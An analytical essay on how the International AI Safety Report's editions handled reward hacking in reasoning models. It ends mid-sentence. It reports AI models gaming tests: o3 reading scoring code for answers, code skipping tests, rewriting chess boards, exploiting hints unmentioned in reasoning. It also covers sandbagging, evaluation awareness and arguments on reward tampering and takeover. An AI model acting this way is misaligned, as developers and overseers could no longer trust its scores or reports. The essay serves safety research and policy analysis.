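# How the International AI Safety Report treated reward hacking in reasoning models

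## The Report, how it is written, and what reward hacking is

The International AI Safety Report is a recurring review of research on what advanced AI systems can do, what risks they carry, and how developers might reduce those risks. Independent researchers write it with the backing of about thirty governments. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at the Université de Montréal, chairs it. The report covers reward hacking, which many researchers call specification gaming. An AI system hacks its reward when it uses a shortcut to score well on a training or evaluation objective without doing what its developers intended.

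Reward hacking became more important with the arrival of reasoning models, language models that developers train to write out intermediate steps before the final answer. The Report's October 2025 update describes these models and their training but does not mention reward hacking. The next full edition, published less than four months later, names and defines it.

### The series so far

In November 2023 the UK hosted the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, where the attending countries agreed to support a common scientific report. The UK then commissioned Bengio to chair it, according to a short UK government notice, *International AI Safety Report* (2024). The interim version, Bengio's *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), came out in May 2024 with 75 contributing experts. The first full edition, Bengio's *International AI Safety Report* (2025), followed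 in January 2025 with 96.

The main text of the January 2025 report covers evidence published before 5 December 2024. OpenAI had announced o1, an early reasoning model, that September, but it released the first test results of the much stronger o3 after the cutoff. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, in January. Bengio covered o3 and R1 in a note at the front of the report.

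Bengio, Clare and Prunkl explain in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that they added shorter Key Updates between editions because a yearly schedule was too slow. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) published the first of the two updates in October 2025 under the title *International AI Safety Report*. It covers new capabilities and their implications for risk. Bengio's *Second Key Update* (2025) covers technical safeguards and risk management, and the Australian government's *Second key update* (2025) dates it to 25 November. The second full edition, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), came out on 3 February 2026, shortly before a summit in India.

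No further edition or Key Update seems to have followed by early December 2026. Bengio also co-chairs the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a separate body with a confusingly similar job. That panel's first report came out on 1 July 2026 and is not part of this series. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) covered it.

### Who decides the text

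When the UK government announced the Report's drafting principles, it cited the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) as a model. The most important difference is that government delegates approve the IPCC's summaries for policymakers line by line, while no government has that power over the Report.

Governments nominate people to an Expert Advisory Panel, which comments on drafts. The contributors' page in both the October 2025 update and the February 2026 report says that the panel "provided technical feedback only". The independent writers, under the Chair, had full discretion over the content, but the Chair has "ultimate responsibility". The UK government's *International Scientific Report on Advanced AI Safety* (2024), which set the rules for the interim version and the first full edition, gives the Chair the final say if he and the writers disagree. He picks the writers,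 sets the scope and has the last word on the wording. The writers' full discretion is therefore best understood as freedom from governments. Under the same rules, the Chair decides if panel members cannot agree among themselves, and anyone still unhappy with the near-final draft may have a differing view noted in a footnote or an appendix.

People outside the panel also review the Report. For the February 2026 edition, a writing team of over 30 first sent early drafts to outside specialists. A consolidated draft then went to the panel, to a group of senior researchers, to civil society organisations, and to companies including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The writers incorporated comments "where appropriate", so being listed as a reviewer doesn't mean that someone agreed with the result. The October 2025 update has much shorter acknowledgements, which list five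 individuals for comments and feedback but no companies or civil society groups.

The United States had a representative on the panel for the January 2025 report, but it is not among the 29 nations that Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) list in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, alongside the UN, the EU and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026) quotes Bengio as saying that the US gave feedback on earlier versions but declined to sign the final one. He called the decision largely symbolic, which fits the panel's rules, since no government can dictate or block the text.

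Every edition also has a disclaimer. In the interim version, the January 2025 report and the October 2025 update, it states that the text "does not represent the views of" the Chair, any individual writer or adviser, or any supporting government. The February 2026 edition softened this to "does not necessarily represent". Either way, nobody can fairly treat what the Report says or omits as Bengio's personal opinion or as the position of a country on the panel.

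In the reference list of the January 2025 report, an asterisk marks a report published by a for-profit AI company, or a preprint at least half of whose authors list an affiliation with one. The writers describe the mark as informational and not exhaustive. A well-known 2022 paper on training language models with human feedback, written largely by OpenAI staff, has no asterisk, apparently because it appeared at a conference rather than as a preprint. A comparable preprint from Anthropic has one. A missing asterisk therefore does not show that a finding came from outside the industry. This matters especially when judging evidence on reward hacking, because often only the companies that train the leading models can observe the training.

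### How the training works

Developers first train a language model on enormous amounts of text, then train it further on particular tasks. The January 2025 report calls this second stage fine-tuning and gives a simple outline of it. Researchers give the model tasks, mark good responses as positive examples and mistakes as negative ones, and update the model to favour what worked. Reinforcement learning follows this pattern, and its results depend heavily on where the marks come from.

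In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the rewards come from people, who rate answers or choose between them. Developers usually train a second model to predict these judgements, because people cannot read every answer the language model produces. The language model then learns to write the kind of answers people rate highly. This is how developers taught chatbots to follow instructions and hold a natural conversation.

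Outcome-based reinforcement learning replaces the rater with a check on the final result. The developer picks a problem that a program can grade, such as a calculation with a known answer or a piece of code with tests. The model makes several attempts, each time writing out its intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, and then an answer. The program grades each answer, commonly with a 1 for a pass and a 0 for a fail. A training algorithm compares each attempt's score with the average for that problem and adjusts the model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its output. This makes the model a little more likely to write what it wrote in the better attempts and a little less likely to write what it wrote in the worse ones. The process then repeats with another problem.

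Bengio and colleagues explain in the October 2025 update that rewarding correct solutions strengthens a model's ability to solve complex problems without requiring larger new datasets. But in its simplest form, this training gives the same reward of 1 to a sound proof, a lucky guess and a trick that exploits the checker, and it strengthens all three. Human raters also make mistakes, and a confident wrong answer can persuade them. But a person might at least notice that a piece of code is strange, while an automatic test detects only what its author thought to test for.

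### An invented example

Suppose a coding model has to write a function that sorts customer records by date. (The case and its numbers are made up.) The model can see the tests that will grade its work, and it gets a reward of 1 if they all pass and 0 if any fails. It can write a real sorting function, which passes 70% of the time because the task is fairly hard. Or it can special-case the tests by writing code that recognises the exact test inputs and returns the expected outputs, which passes 100% of the time but does nothing useful for any other input. For simplicity, assume that a real sorting function works properly whenever it passes.

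Let *p* be the share of attempts in which the model special-cases. Its average reward is

0.7 × (1 − *p*) + 1 × *p* = 0.7 + 0.3*p*

and the share of attempts that yield a working program is 0.7 × (1 − *p*). The first quantity goes up with *p* and the second goes down.

Say the model starts out special-casing 5% of the time. In 1,000 attempts, 50 are special-cased and all of them pass. The other 950 are honest, and 665 of those pass. The average reward is 0.715. A special-cased attempt therefore scores 0.285 above the average, while honest attempts score 0.015 below it on average. Training still reinforces the honest attempts that pass, but on balance it shifts the model towards special-casing, and nothing in the reward counteracts that shift.

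| Share of attempts that special-case | Measured pass rate | Programs that really work |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 70% | 70% |
| 5% | 71.5% | 66.5% |
| 50% | 85% | 35% |
| 95% | 98.5% | 3.5% |

A developer who looks only at the middle column sees a model getting steadily better at programming.

In this example, training can strengthen special-casing only if the model already does it at least occasionally. The advantage of cheating also depends on how hard the task is to solve honestly. If honest solutions passed 95% of the time, that advantage would shrink from 0.3 to 0.05, and training on honest successes may well raise the honest pass rate. Better checking helps too. If the developer adds hidden tests and gives special-cased code a 0 whenever those tests catch it, honest work gets a higher average reward only if the tests catch more than 30% of the cheating. Real models have many more than two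 options, though, and a check that stops one shortcut may leave a subtler one with the highest reward.

### A wrong reward and a wrong lesson

The fault in the sorting example lies in the reward, because the developer wanted working software but rewarded passed tests. This is goal misspecification, which the glossary of the January 2025 report defines as a mismatch between the objective given to an AI and the developer's intention, leading to unintended or undesired behaviour. Reward hacking occurs when a system exploits such a mismatch. A badly chosen reward can remain harmless for a long time if no attempt happens to find a way to exploit it.

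Goal misgeneralisation can happen even when the reward is right. The glossary defines it as a system pursuing its objective correctly during training but applying it in unintended ways in a different environment. If the tests in the invented example were flawless, the model could earn its reward only by writing good code. But it could still learn either of two goals, "write code that does what the user needs" or "make the tests pass", because both produce the same behaviour and reward during training. If a user later supplied a correct program and a faulty test, a model that had learned the second goal would break the program to pass the test.

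A better checker fixes the sorting example but not the example of the user with the faulty test, where the checker wasn't at fault. There, the developer needs training situations in which the two lessons lead to different behavior.

In practice the two problems can combine. A model might learn a shortcut from a flawed reward and then apply a broader version of it in situations where no rewards are given. Much of the worry about reward hacking concerns this second step.

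### The disputed question

Does outcome-based training of reasoning models cause reward hacking, and if so, does reward hacking lead to wider misalignment? The Report defines misalignment as an AI's propensity to use its capabilities in ways that conflict with human intentions or values. By that definition, a model that games unit tests is already misaligned in a small way, but how far this behavior generalizes is an open question.

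The arithmetic above gives a reason to expect some reward hacking wherever a check has a gap that the model can find. Only measurement can show how common such gaps are in real training and how quickly developers close them. Researchers have started on this, and *AISN #82* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports a new benchmark for how often AI models cheat on various tasks.

The harder question is what a model has learned when it special-cases tests. It may have learned a narrow trick about tests, in which case repairing the tests should end the problem. Or training may have strengthened a more general tendency to score well by any available means. Then the behaviour should also appear in tasks unrelated to the original flaw, for instance as attempts to hide things from a monitor. These predictions differ enough that experiments can distinguish between the two explanations.

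*Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), by the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, concerns an incident in the summer of 2026, when AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel concluded that agents trained by today's methods can end up with their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done. This finding is serious, but it is broader than reward hacking, and the panel also concluded that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The panel is not a fully independent check on the Report, because Bengio helps to lead both.

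The two bodies also define loss of control differently, and this is the outcome that makes their dispute matter to governments. The January 2025 Report defines it as a scenario in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. The panel's definition requires only that humans cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. An agent that its operators shut down only after several failed attempts could meet the panel's definition but fall far short of the Report's.

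## From the October 2025 update to the February 2026 report

### What the October 2025 update covers

The October 2025 update attributes much of the year's progress, including many of the biggest gains, to two newer methods. Developers had begun to reward models for correct solutions during training. They also let models use more computing power while answering, so that a model could write a longer chain of reasoning or try several approaches before settling on an answer. Developers were still building bigger models as well, and the four largest at that point had all come out in 2025.

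Those gains were large. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, the best models went from solving about 40% in late 2024 to over 60%. The October 2025 update also reports that the length of tasks leading models could complete half the time, measured by how long they take a human, grew in a year from 18 minutes to more than two hours. The update says rewards for correct answers help models learn "more reliable problem-solving approaches". They can, but as the invented sorting example showed, the same reward also strengthens any trick that gets past the checker.

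The International AI Safety Report discusses issues related to this problem in a few places. It notes that reasoning models sometimes reach correct answers through flawed logic. It describes systems that pair a language model with a program that checks every step of a proof, which is one way to avoid giving full marks for a lucky guess. It also warns that benchmark scores can be too high, but the cause it discusses is memorisation. In one analysis of SWE-bench Verified, up to 35% of the models' text matched the benchmark problems word for word, compared with 18% for similar tasks from other benchmarks. Keeping test questions out of the training data would help with memorisation, but it would not stop a model from tampering with the test.

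A short section called "Monitoring and controllability" deals with misbehaviour. Some models can detect that they are in a test and change their behaviour. In a small number of demonstrations, models produced outputs that could mislead evaluators, for example by underperforming. A model's written reasoning may also differ from the process that produced its answer. The section cautions that most of the evidence came from theory and laboratory experiments, and cites research which found that these abilities were not yet sophisticated enough to cause harm in deployment.

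The update never mentions reward hacking, specification gaming or misspecification. It also does not link the new training to the behaviour described in the section on monitoring. A policymaker could learn from it that reinforcement learning had made models much better at programming and that models sometimes mislead evaluators, but not that the training itself can reward cheating.

The document does not explain the omission. It states only that its chapter on risks focuses on "selected risk areas where significant new evidence has emerged". Significant new evidence on reward hacking had emerged by then, some of it in a paper the document cites.

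### The evidence that was already public

That paper is *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, by Chen and colleagues (2025) at Anthropic. The October 2025 update cites it only for the point that written reasoning can be unfaithful, which was its main subject. The researchers gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as an answer hidden in the question's metadata. Whenever the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the written reasoning mentioned it. On average, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39%.

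The same paper includes an experiment on reward hacking. The researchers built six training environments with hints that pointed to wrong answers, and rewarded the model for choosing those answers. In all six, the model learned to exploit the hint on more than 99% of questions, but in five of them it mentioned the hint less than 2% of the time. Because the researchers planted the loopholes, the 99% figure is weak evidence of how often models find loopholes in ordinary training. The experiment does show that training can teach a model to use a rewarded hack almost every time, and that the model's chain of thought may rarely mention the hack.

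In March 2025, OpenAI had published evidence from a less artificial setting. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, Baker and colleagues (2025) studied a reasoning model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during its training on programming tasks. The model had to write code that passed tests, much as in the sorting example, and it found two ways to pass without doing the work. It could end the program before all the tests had run, or raise an exception that made the testing software skip tests. Neither trick depended on the details of a particular task, so training could reinforce them repeatedly.

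The team then had another model, GPT-4o, look for these hacks in the records of the training run. It caught 95% of them when it could read the chain of thought as well as the actions, and 60% when it could read only the actions. These detection rates don't measure how often the model cheated. But this time the loopholes were mistakes in a leading company's own training setup, rather than ones planted for an experiment, and outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering them.

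In June 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking*. It reported that OpenAI's o3 had reward hacked in 39 of 128 attempts (30%) at RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. One of these tasks was to make a program run faster. Instead, o3 traced its way back through the scoring program to the correct answer, which that program had already calculated, and returned it. On HCAST, a larger and more varied set of software tasks, METR found only 8 hacks in 1,087 attempts, less than 1%.

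The rate of cheating varied by a factor of about forty between two sets of tasks, so no single number can describe how often a model cheats. The difference may be partly because models could read the scoring code in RE-Bench. METR asked o3 ten times whether this kind of behaviour was in line with what the user wanted, and it answered no every time, so it is unlikely that o3 simply misunderstood the task. METR tested finished models, so it could not establish what in their training had caused the behaviour.

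The October 2025 update cites four METR documents, including the sources for the figures on task length, but not this one. By the time the update came out, there was good evidence that training with automatic checks can teach a reasoning model to cheat those checks, and that at least one leading model cheated often on some tasks. None of the three publications settled whether this cheating spreads to behaviour unrelated to tests.

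### The November 2025 update

The November 2025 update does not mention reward hacking either, although it deals with technical safeguards. It notes that developers struggle to specify desired behaviour precisely enough for models to exhibit it reliably, and that human feedback can be inconsistent, systematically flawed or incomplete. Both points concern what developers reward, but the discussion is about people who rate answers and does not cover the automatic checks used to train reasoning models.

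The International AI Safety Report cites Baker and colleagues' study only as an example of a tool that monitors a model's chain of thought. It also warns generally that feedback based on the chain of thought may lead a model to conceal suspicious steps while still producing undesired outputs. Baker and colleagues had observed this with reward hacking, but the report cites other papers to support the warning.

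The November 2025 update also reports that when researchers trained models to write insecure code, the models then gave malicious advice on unrelated topics. The update presents this as a danger of fine-tuning models for harmful purposes. The result also makes it more plausible that learning to cheat on tests could have wider effects, but the experiment didn't test that. The researchers trained the models directly on examples of bad code, whereas a reward hacker finds its own shortcut and receives a reward for it.

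### How the February 2026 report defines reward hacking

In the February 2026 report, Bengio and colleagues finally name the problem reward hacking, which they define as the use of "unintended shortcuts" that earn a model a good score in training or in an evaluation, even though the model has not done what was wanted.

The rest of the discussion is mostly about testing. One of the seven key developments listed at the front of the report is that reliable safety testing before release has become harder. The report explains that models more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before deployment. The executive summary repeats this under loss of control. The full section on loss of control adds that models have become better at reward hacking their evaluations. It gives no rates, although METR's had been public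 for eight months.

The definition appears in a passage about models that undermine oversight. Just before it, the report describes models that scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. The report also quotes from o3's chain of thought in two tests. In one, called Lazy Checklist, evaluators gave o3 unrealistic tasks to see if it would falsely mark them complete, and o3 wrote that this might be the purpose of the test.

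Grouped with these behaviors, reward hacking looks like another way for a model to fool its evaluators. But the International AI Safety Report doesn't adequately explain how loopholes lead to hidden dangers. A model that deliberately underperforms hides what it can do, whereas a shortcut usually raises the score, so an evaluator who misses it will think the model is more capable than it is.

Reward hacking could still hide a danger. An evaluator who notices the shortcut and throws out the attempt has not learned whether the model could have done the task without it. If the test measures behaviour, such as whether a model follows safety rules, a model that has learned to pass the test without following the rules elsewhere will seem safer than it is. The International AI Safety Report does mention that dangerous propensities, as well as capabilities, could go unnoticed, and the argument is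 much stronger for propensities.

At the end of the section, the writers list reward hacking as part of the growing evidence of "deceptive capabilities". They define deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, whether or not it is intentional. Special-casing tests would count as deception under this definition if it convinced a developer that the code worked. But many readers will understand deception as something more deliberate, and a model can special-case tests openly, in code that anyone can read.

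For reward hacking, the section relies on one source, which it cites in both places and marks with the asterisk for industry work. It cites this source when discussing models that hack tests of their performance and learn to obfuscate their plans to do so. That closely matches what Baker and colleagues had published seven months before the October 2025 update.

### Box 2.5 and the causes of misalignment

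The February 2026 report covers causes separately in Box 2.5, "How can misalignment arise?", which describes two routes. The box's example of goal misspecification is an experiment in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human evaluators that the answers were correct, but no better at producing correct answers. This fits the report's definition of reward hacking, although the box does not use the term.

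The International AI Safety Report illustrates goal misgeneralisation with an AI agent that researchers trained to collect a coin, which was always in the same place. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old location. The reward had been correct throughout, but during training the agent had always earned it by going to that spot.

Box 2.5 defines misalignment as a model acquiring goals that conflict with its developers' intentions. The main text calls a system misaligned if it has a propensity to behave in ways that conflict with the intentions of developers, users or society. A model that games unit tests meets the second definition but may not have acquired a conflicting goal. Because the report moves between the two definitions, it does not address whether reward hacking reflects such a goal, which is the question about reward hacking that researchers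 most need to answer.

### Training in the other chapters

The chapter on how developers build AI systems names the new training method, which the October 2025 update did not, as reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Developers use it for tasks that require factual correctness, such as mathematics and programming. Bengio and colleagues do not warn here that a model may learn to exploit the verifier. They explain that developers typically alternate between further training and testing until the results show that the model meets the desired specifications. If the tests have loopholes, this cycle could favour models that exploit them, because a developer would stop when the scores looked good.

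In its chapter on technical challenges, the International AI Safety Report describes reward hacking without using the term. It says that when developers turn their aims into a mathematical target for training, the target frequently leaves out some of what they want. A developer might train a model to predict the next word, for instance, but actually want a product that is accurate and helpful. The report also says that models can answer multiple-choice questions through shortcuts, which inflates their scores.

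The section on safeguards says more about flawed rewards, but again focuses on human judgement. The report calls positive feedback from people a flawed proxy for beneficial behaviour and links it to sycophancy, the tendency of models to pander to users. In its example, a user asks for an opinion on a haiku, and the model praises it without noticing that the last line has six syllables instead of five. Researchers are trying to help people judge difficult answers by giving them AI assistance. These methods have limited reliability so far, and the public does not know how much developers use them to train the most advanced models.

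The International AI Safety Report lists human feedback, training against attacks, and monitoring of the chain of thought among the safeguards in its technical table. The table omits measures that make automatic graders harder to cheat, such as hidden tests or regular searches for loopholes. The section on loss of control comes closest, describing more diverse training environments as a promising direction. This also suggests that the report treats reward hacking mainly as a difficulty for people who evaluate models, although the most obvious response for a developer would often be to fix the grader before training.

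### More capable systems and feedback

One sentence in the section on loss of control does deal directly with training. Bengio and colleagues write that, according to early evidence, more capable AI systems are more likely to "exploit feedback processes by discovering unwanted behaviours that are mistakenly rewarded". This describes reward hacking during training, although the sentence does not use the term or mention reasoning models. It also goes beyond the claim that models cheat on tests. If it is right, a reward flaw that is harmless with today's model could become a problem with a more capable one, even if the developer changes nothing else.

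The January 2025 report had presented arguments on both sides of whether misalignment gets worse as systems improve. The February 2026 report gives no counterargument to the sentence. It first states that it remains unclear whether existing research will be enough to deal with misalignment. After the sentence, it adds a further reason for concern, that better capabilities could help a system pursue misaligned goals and deceive the people overseeing it. The section does not mention the possible objections that a more capable model also understands instructions better, or that developers will improve their graders as their models improve.

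The same section still includes more general doubts. Some experts consider catastrophic loss of control implausible, either because AI systems will never have the necessary capabilities or because monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour. These experts could be right even if models exploit flawed feedback more and more often, so their view does not really address the sentence about feedback. The report also acknowledges that there is not enough evidence to determine whether and how today's capabilities and propensities would scale up to a risk of losing control. Its chapter on technical challenges adds that misbehaviour seen in experiments may not carry over to real-world use.

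## How the Report described scientific agreement, and whether the wording holds up

The Report tells policymakers how sure scientists are in several ways. Some phrases describe how far experts agree, others how strong the evidence is or how likely an outcome is. These can differ, since researchers can agree on something nobody has tested, and a few good experiments can establish something before most of the field has heard about it.

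### What the phrases measure

| Wording | Document | Subject | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Experts agree" | January 2025 report | Existing systems pose no meaningful risk of active loss of control | Agreement |
| "high degree of convergence" | February 2026 report | The report's core findings | Agreement |
| "evidence is mixed" | January 2025 report | Whether goal misspecification will become easier or harder to address | Strength of evidence |
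| "little evidence" | January 2025 report | Goal misgeneralisation as a major cause of misalignment in general-purpose AI | Strength of evidence |
| "a small number of demonstrations" | October 2025 update | Models that mislead evaluators | Strength of evidence |
| "Early evidence suggests" | February 2026 report | More capable systems exploit flawed feedback more | Strength of evidence |
| "varies greatly" | Both full editions | Opinion on the likelihood of loss of control | Disagreement about likelihood |

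The firmest of these is "Experts agree", used for the claim that current AI systems lack the capabilities for active loss of control, in which the systems themselves undermine human control. In the passive kind, people gradually hand decisions over to AI systems. The January 2025 report cites no survey or other source for the agreement, which its executive summary calls a "broad consensus". The report published a year later makes the claim without appealing to experts. It gives reasons that readers can check, for example that AI agents fail at long tasks and that models cannot reliably pass the identity checks needed to rent cloud computing.

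The February 2026 report follows the phrase "high degree of convergence" with a list of core findings: capabilities are improving faster than many experts expected, there is much more evidence on several risks, and risk management is improving but insufficient. Reward hacking is not on the list, so the phrase is not evidence that experts agree about it.

The phrase "varies greatly" does not indicate how likely loss of control is. In the January 2025 report, some experts consider it implausible, some consider it likely, and others consider its likelihood modest but its severity high enough to deserve attention. The key points on loss of control in the February 2026 report mention only people who find it implausible and people who find it likely enough to deserve attention. Neither edition estimates how many experts hold each view.

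The change in the wording about flawed feedback matters more for reward hacking. According to the January 2025 version, some evidence suggested that more capable systems become more likely to exploit feedback, "at least in some contexts". The February 2026 version calls the evidence "early" but leaves out the limit on contexts. That limit was worth keeping, because METR had found that o3 cheated far more often on one set of tasks than on another.

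"Little evidence" is also ambiguous because it can mean that researchers looked hard for something and rarely found it, or that few of them looked. Bengio notes in the January 2025 report that researchers had observed goal misgeneralisation in narrow AI systems, such as the agent that learned to go to a coin's usual location. For general-purpose systems, the phrase reflects the state of research more than the safety of the systems.

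### The missing scale

The IPCC has formal rules for this problem. In their *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (2010), Mastrandrea and colleagues ask authors to rate evidence as limited, medium or robust, and to rate agreement separately as low, medium or high. Authors use the two ratings to choose a level of confidence, from very low to very high. When they can estimate a probability, they use words with fixed meanings, such as "likely" for at least 66% and "very likely" for at least 90%.

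Neither the introductions to the two full editions of the International AI Safety Report nor the October 2025 update defines a comparable scale. The closest thing in the update is a prediction from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre that AI will "almost certainly" make cyber offence more effective by 2027, reported with the agency's range of 95–100%. The update gives no such numbers for misbehaving models.

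Separate ratings would have helped in the discussion of loss of control. The January 2025 report says that experts disagree about its likelihood because the evidence is mixed. But experts can also disagree because they interpret the same evidence differently, as the report notes in its key findings. A policymaker would want to know which reason applies, since more experiments might settle a disagreement caused by mixed evidence but may do little for one about interpretation.

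A scale would also have had drawbacks. It would still have depended on someone's judgement, and an official label could make a handful of recent preprints look more settled than they are. Much of the evidence on reward hacking also comes from companies whose work outsiders cannot easily check. Still, the Report could have rated that evidence as limited without inventing a probability.

"Consensus" fits the Report only loosely, because the Chair has final say over the text and advisers can disagree with it. The January 2025 report acknowledges that a scientific consensus on the risks was "still being forged". Where it does claim consensus, the agreement is sometimes about what to study, which is much easier to reach than agreement on the answers. For example, it lists questions on which researchers broadly agree that progress would be useful, including how to design AI that behaves reliably.

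### Bengio's stronger claims elsewhere

Some readers will think the Report was too cautious, and they can cite its own Chair, Yoshua Bengio. In February 2025, weeks after the first full edition, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) published *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*. The paper discusses the same two causes of misalignment as the Report, goal misspecification and goal misgeneralisation, and uses the same coin example. Sören Mindermann, the scientific lead of the January 2025 report, was a co-author.

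The paper calls reward hacking "now commonplace". It also states that misalignment risks, including reward hacking, become more likely and more severe as an AI's capabilities grow. The January 2025 report had said only that the evidence was mixed on whether goal misspecification would become easier or harder to address.

The paper's argument relies on Goodhart's law, the idea that a measure stops being a good measure once people optimise for it. Suppose a developer wants quality but can reward only a test score. Raising the score also raises quality at first, but past some point it lowers quality. In an invented example, if the test score is *x* and the real quality is *x* − *x*²/20, quality peaks at 5 when the score is 10. When the score doubles to 20, quality falls back to zero. On this view, a more capable AI is more dangerous because it can push the score further.

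Bengio and his co-authors then go beyond loopholes to reward tampering, in which an AI takes control of the mechanism that delivers its reward. They compare it to a bear that does tricks for fish as a cub but can simply take the fish once it has grown up. They argue that a sufficiently capable reward-seeking agent would likewise have reason to seize its reward mechanism, and then to stop people from switching it off. It might also hide its intentions until it could succeed. If they are right, cheating on a unit test is a mild early form of a potentially catastrophic problem, and the word "mixed" is far too weak.

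But the two documents partly address different questions. The Goodhart argument holds the reward fixed while the AI improves. In practice, developers can also improve the reward, which would move the peak in the example to a higher score. Bengio notes in the January 2025 report that human feedback had substantially reduced some kinds of misalignment, such as unwanted offensive outputs, and that AI tools were starting to help people give better feedback. A given flaw could become more dangerous as AI improves even as developers get better at removing flaws.

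The argument about tampering also depends heavily on theory. The paper cites evidence that leading models are capable of weak forms of tampering, but this evidence comes from scenarios that researchers had engineered. The January 2025 report warns that some key mathematical models of such behaviour wrongly treat every way of generalising from training as equally likely. It adds that researchers do not yet understand well what it means for a general-purpose model to have a "goal". The word "commonplace" also doesn't specify a rate, and one of the two sources cited for it dates from 2016, long before reasoning models.

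The paper also has a different purpose from the report's, since it argues for a particular research programme, an AI that explains the world without pursuing goals, and openly invokes the precautionary principle. A Chair can reasonably argue for more in his own name than in a report written with 95 other experts. Still, the contrast shows that the January 2025 report's caution was a choice about how to present the evidence, because its Chair drew much stronger conclusions from much of the same research.

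### The lesson from ape language

Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, which also helps run the Report's secretariat, worry about the opposite mistake. Their paper *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes. A chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Excitement faded after the psychologist Herb Terrace systematically analysed recordings of another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had unconsciously prompted the signs.

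Summerfield and his co-authors see similar problems in studies of scheming, which they say rely too much on anecdotes, use too few control conditions, have unclear theories and exaggerate their conclusions. In one well-known study, researchers told models to answer some questions wrongly and the models did, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, researchers gave a model two conflicting goals and a menacing story about shutdown. The critics suggest trying the same conflict with a choice between two desserts. If the model wavers there too, the story may be what made the original result seem alarming.

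They also object to language that attributes intentions to models without good evidence. This criticism applies fairly directly to the February 2026 report, which lists reward hacking under "deceptive capabilities". The report defines deception by its observable effects and avoids any claim about consciousness, but a policymaker who sees the word in a summary is unlikely to have that definition in mind.

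The critique is much less damaging to claims about reward hacking itself. Summerfield and colleagues offer something very like reward hacking as the mundane explanation for the apes' behavior, since Nim may have just produced signs until he got his food. They also accept that a large literature exists on specification gaming and related failures, and they consider it a good reason to study whether scheming could arise.

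Summerfield and his co-authors discuss another team's report that reasoning models often cheat against a strong chess program. They accept this for o3, which tried to rewrite the board in 74% of games, but not for DeepSeek's R1, which did so in 8%. They also criticise the team for counting some merely unexpected moves as hacks, because a model might just have played badly.

Good evidence on reward hacking can meet this standard. Whether a program skipped its tests is a matter of fact, and METR reported both how many attempts it examined and how many hacks it found. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, the model chose the rewarded wrong answers far too often for chance to explain. So the critique supports careful wording about deception and hidden goals, but it doesn't justify vague wording about whether reward hacking exists.

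### Safety beyond the model

Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology objects more to the Report's framing than to its level of confidence. His paper *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) responds to the January 2025 Report from the perspective of system safety, an engineering discipline that manages hazards across a whole system, including its people, procedures and organisations. Dobbe argues that the Report too often treats safety as the reliability of a model's outputs.

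He thinks reliability is neither sufficient nor necessary for safety. An accurate facial recognition system can be very dangerous if a government uses it to persecute people. Weather forecasts for aviation are sometimes wrong, but flying can still be safe because pilots get updated measurements and train for sudden changes. He concludes that AI models "cannot be safe in isolation" and that many safety-critical jobs may need simpler tools than general-purpose AI.

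For example, the sorting program that special-cases its tests wastes time but does little harm if a second programmer runs it on real customer records before anyone relies on it. A developer who thinks only about the reward could overlook this check. Dobbe also cites the safety engineer Nancy Leveson's view that the most serious software problems arise when nobody understands what the software should do. Goal misspecification is often a form of this problem, because a developer who can't say exactly what a program is for will struggle to write a reward for it.

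However, a system's designers still need to know how its parts fail. Training can select for behaviour that gets past a particular check, so failures may be concentrated where that check is weak. Adding a second check of the same kind may then give much less protection than the designers expect. A good system-safety analysis would therefore need technical research on reward hacking.

Dobbe credits the January 2025 report with recognising the need for system safety, but notes that its executive summary leaves this out. The February 2026 report goes further by examining how risk depends on the importance of the systems an AI works with, what the AI can access and what it has permission to do. Dobbe is listed as an informal reviewer of that edition, and Shalaleh Rismani, his co-author on earlier work about hazard analysis for AI, was one of its core writers. The new material does not deal specifically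 with reward hacking.

### How the wording compares with later evidence

In the summer of 2026, only months after the Report stated that current systems could not cause loss of control, OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. The breach does not refute the statement, because the Report was describing the systems of early 2026 and used a strict definition of loss of control. But it does show that reassurances about "current" systems can quickly become outdated.

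The most important evidence on whether reward hacking spreads to other behaviour came just before the cutoff for the February 2026 report, which covers research published before December 2025. In November 2025, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*. They gave a model information about ways to cheat, either through extra training documents or in its instructions. They then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming environments from Anthropic's own work, chosen because a model could hack them.

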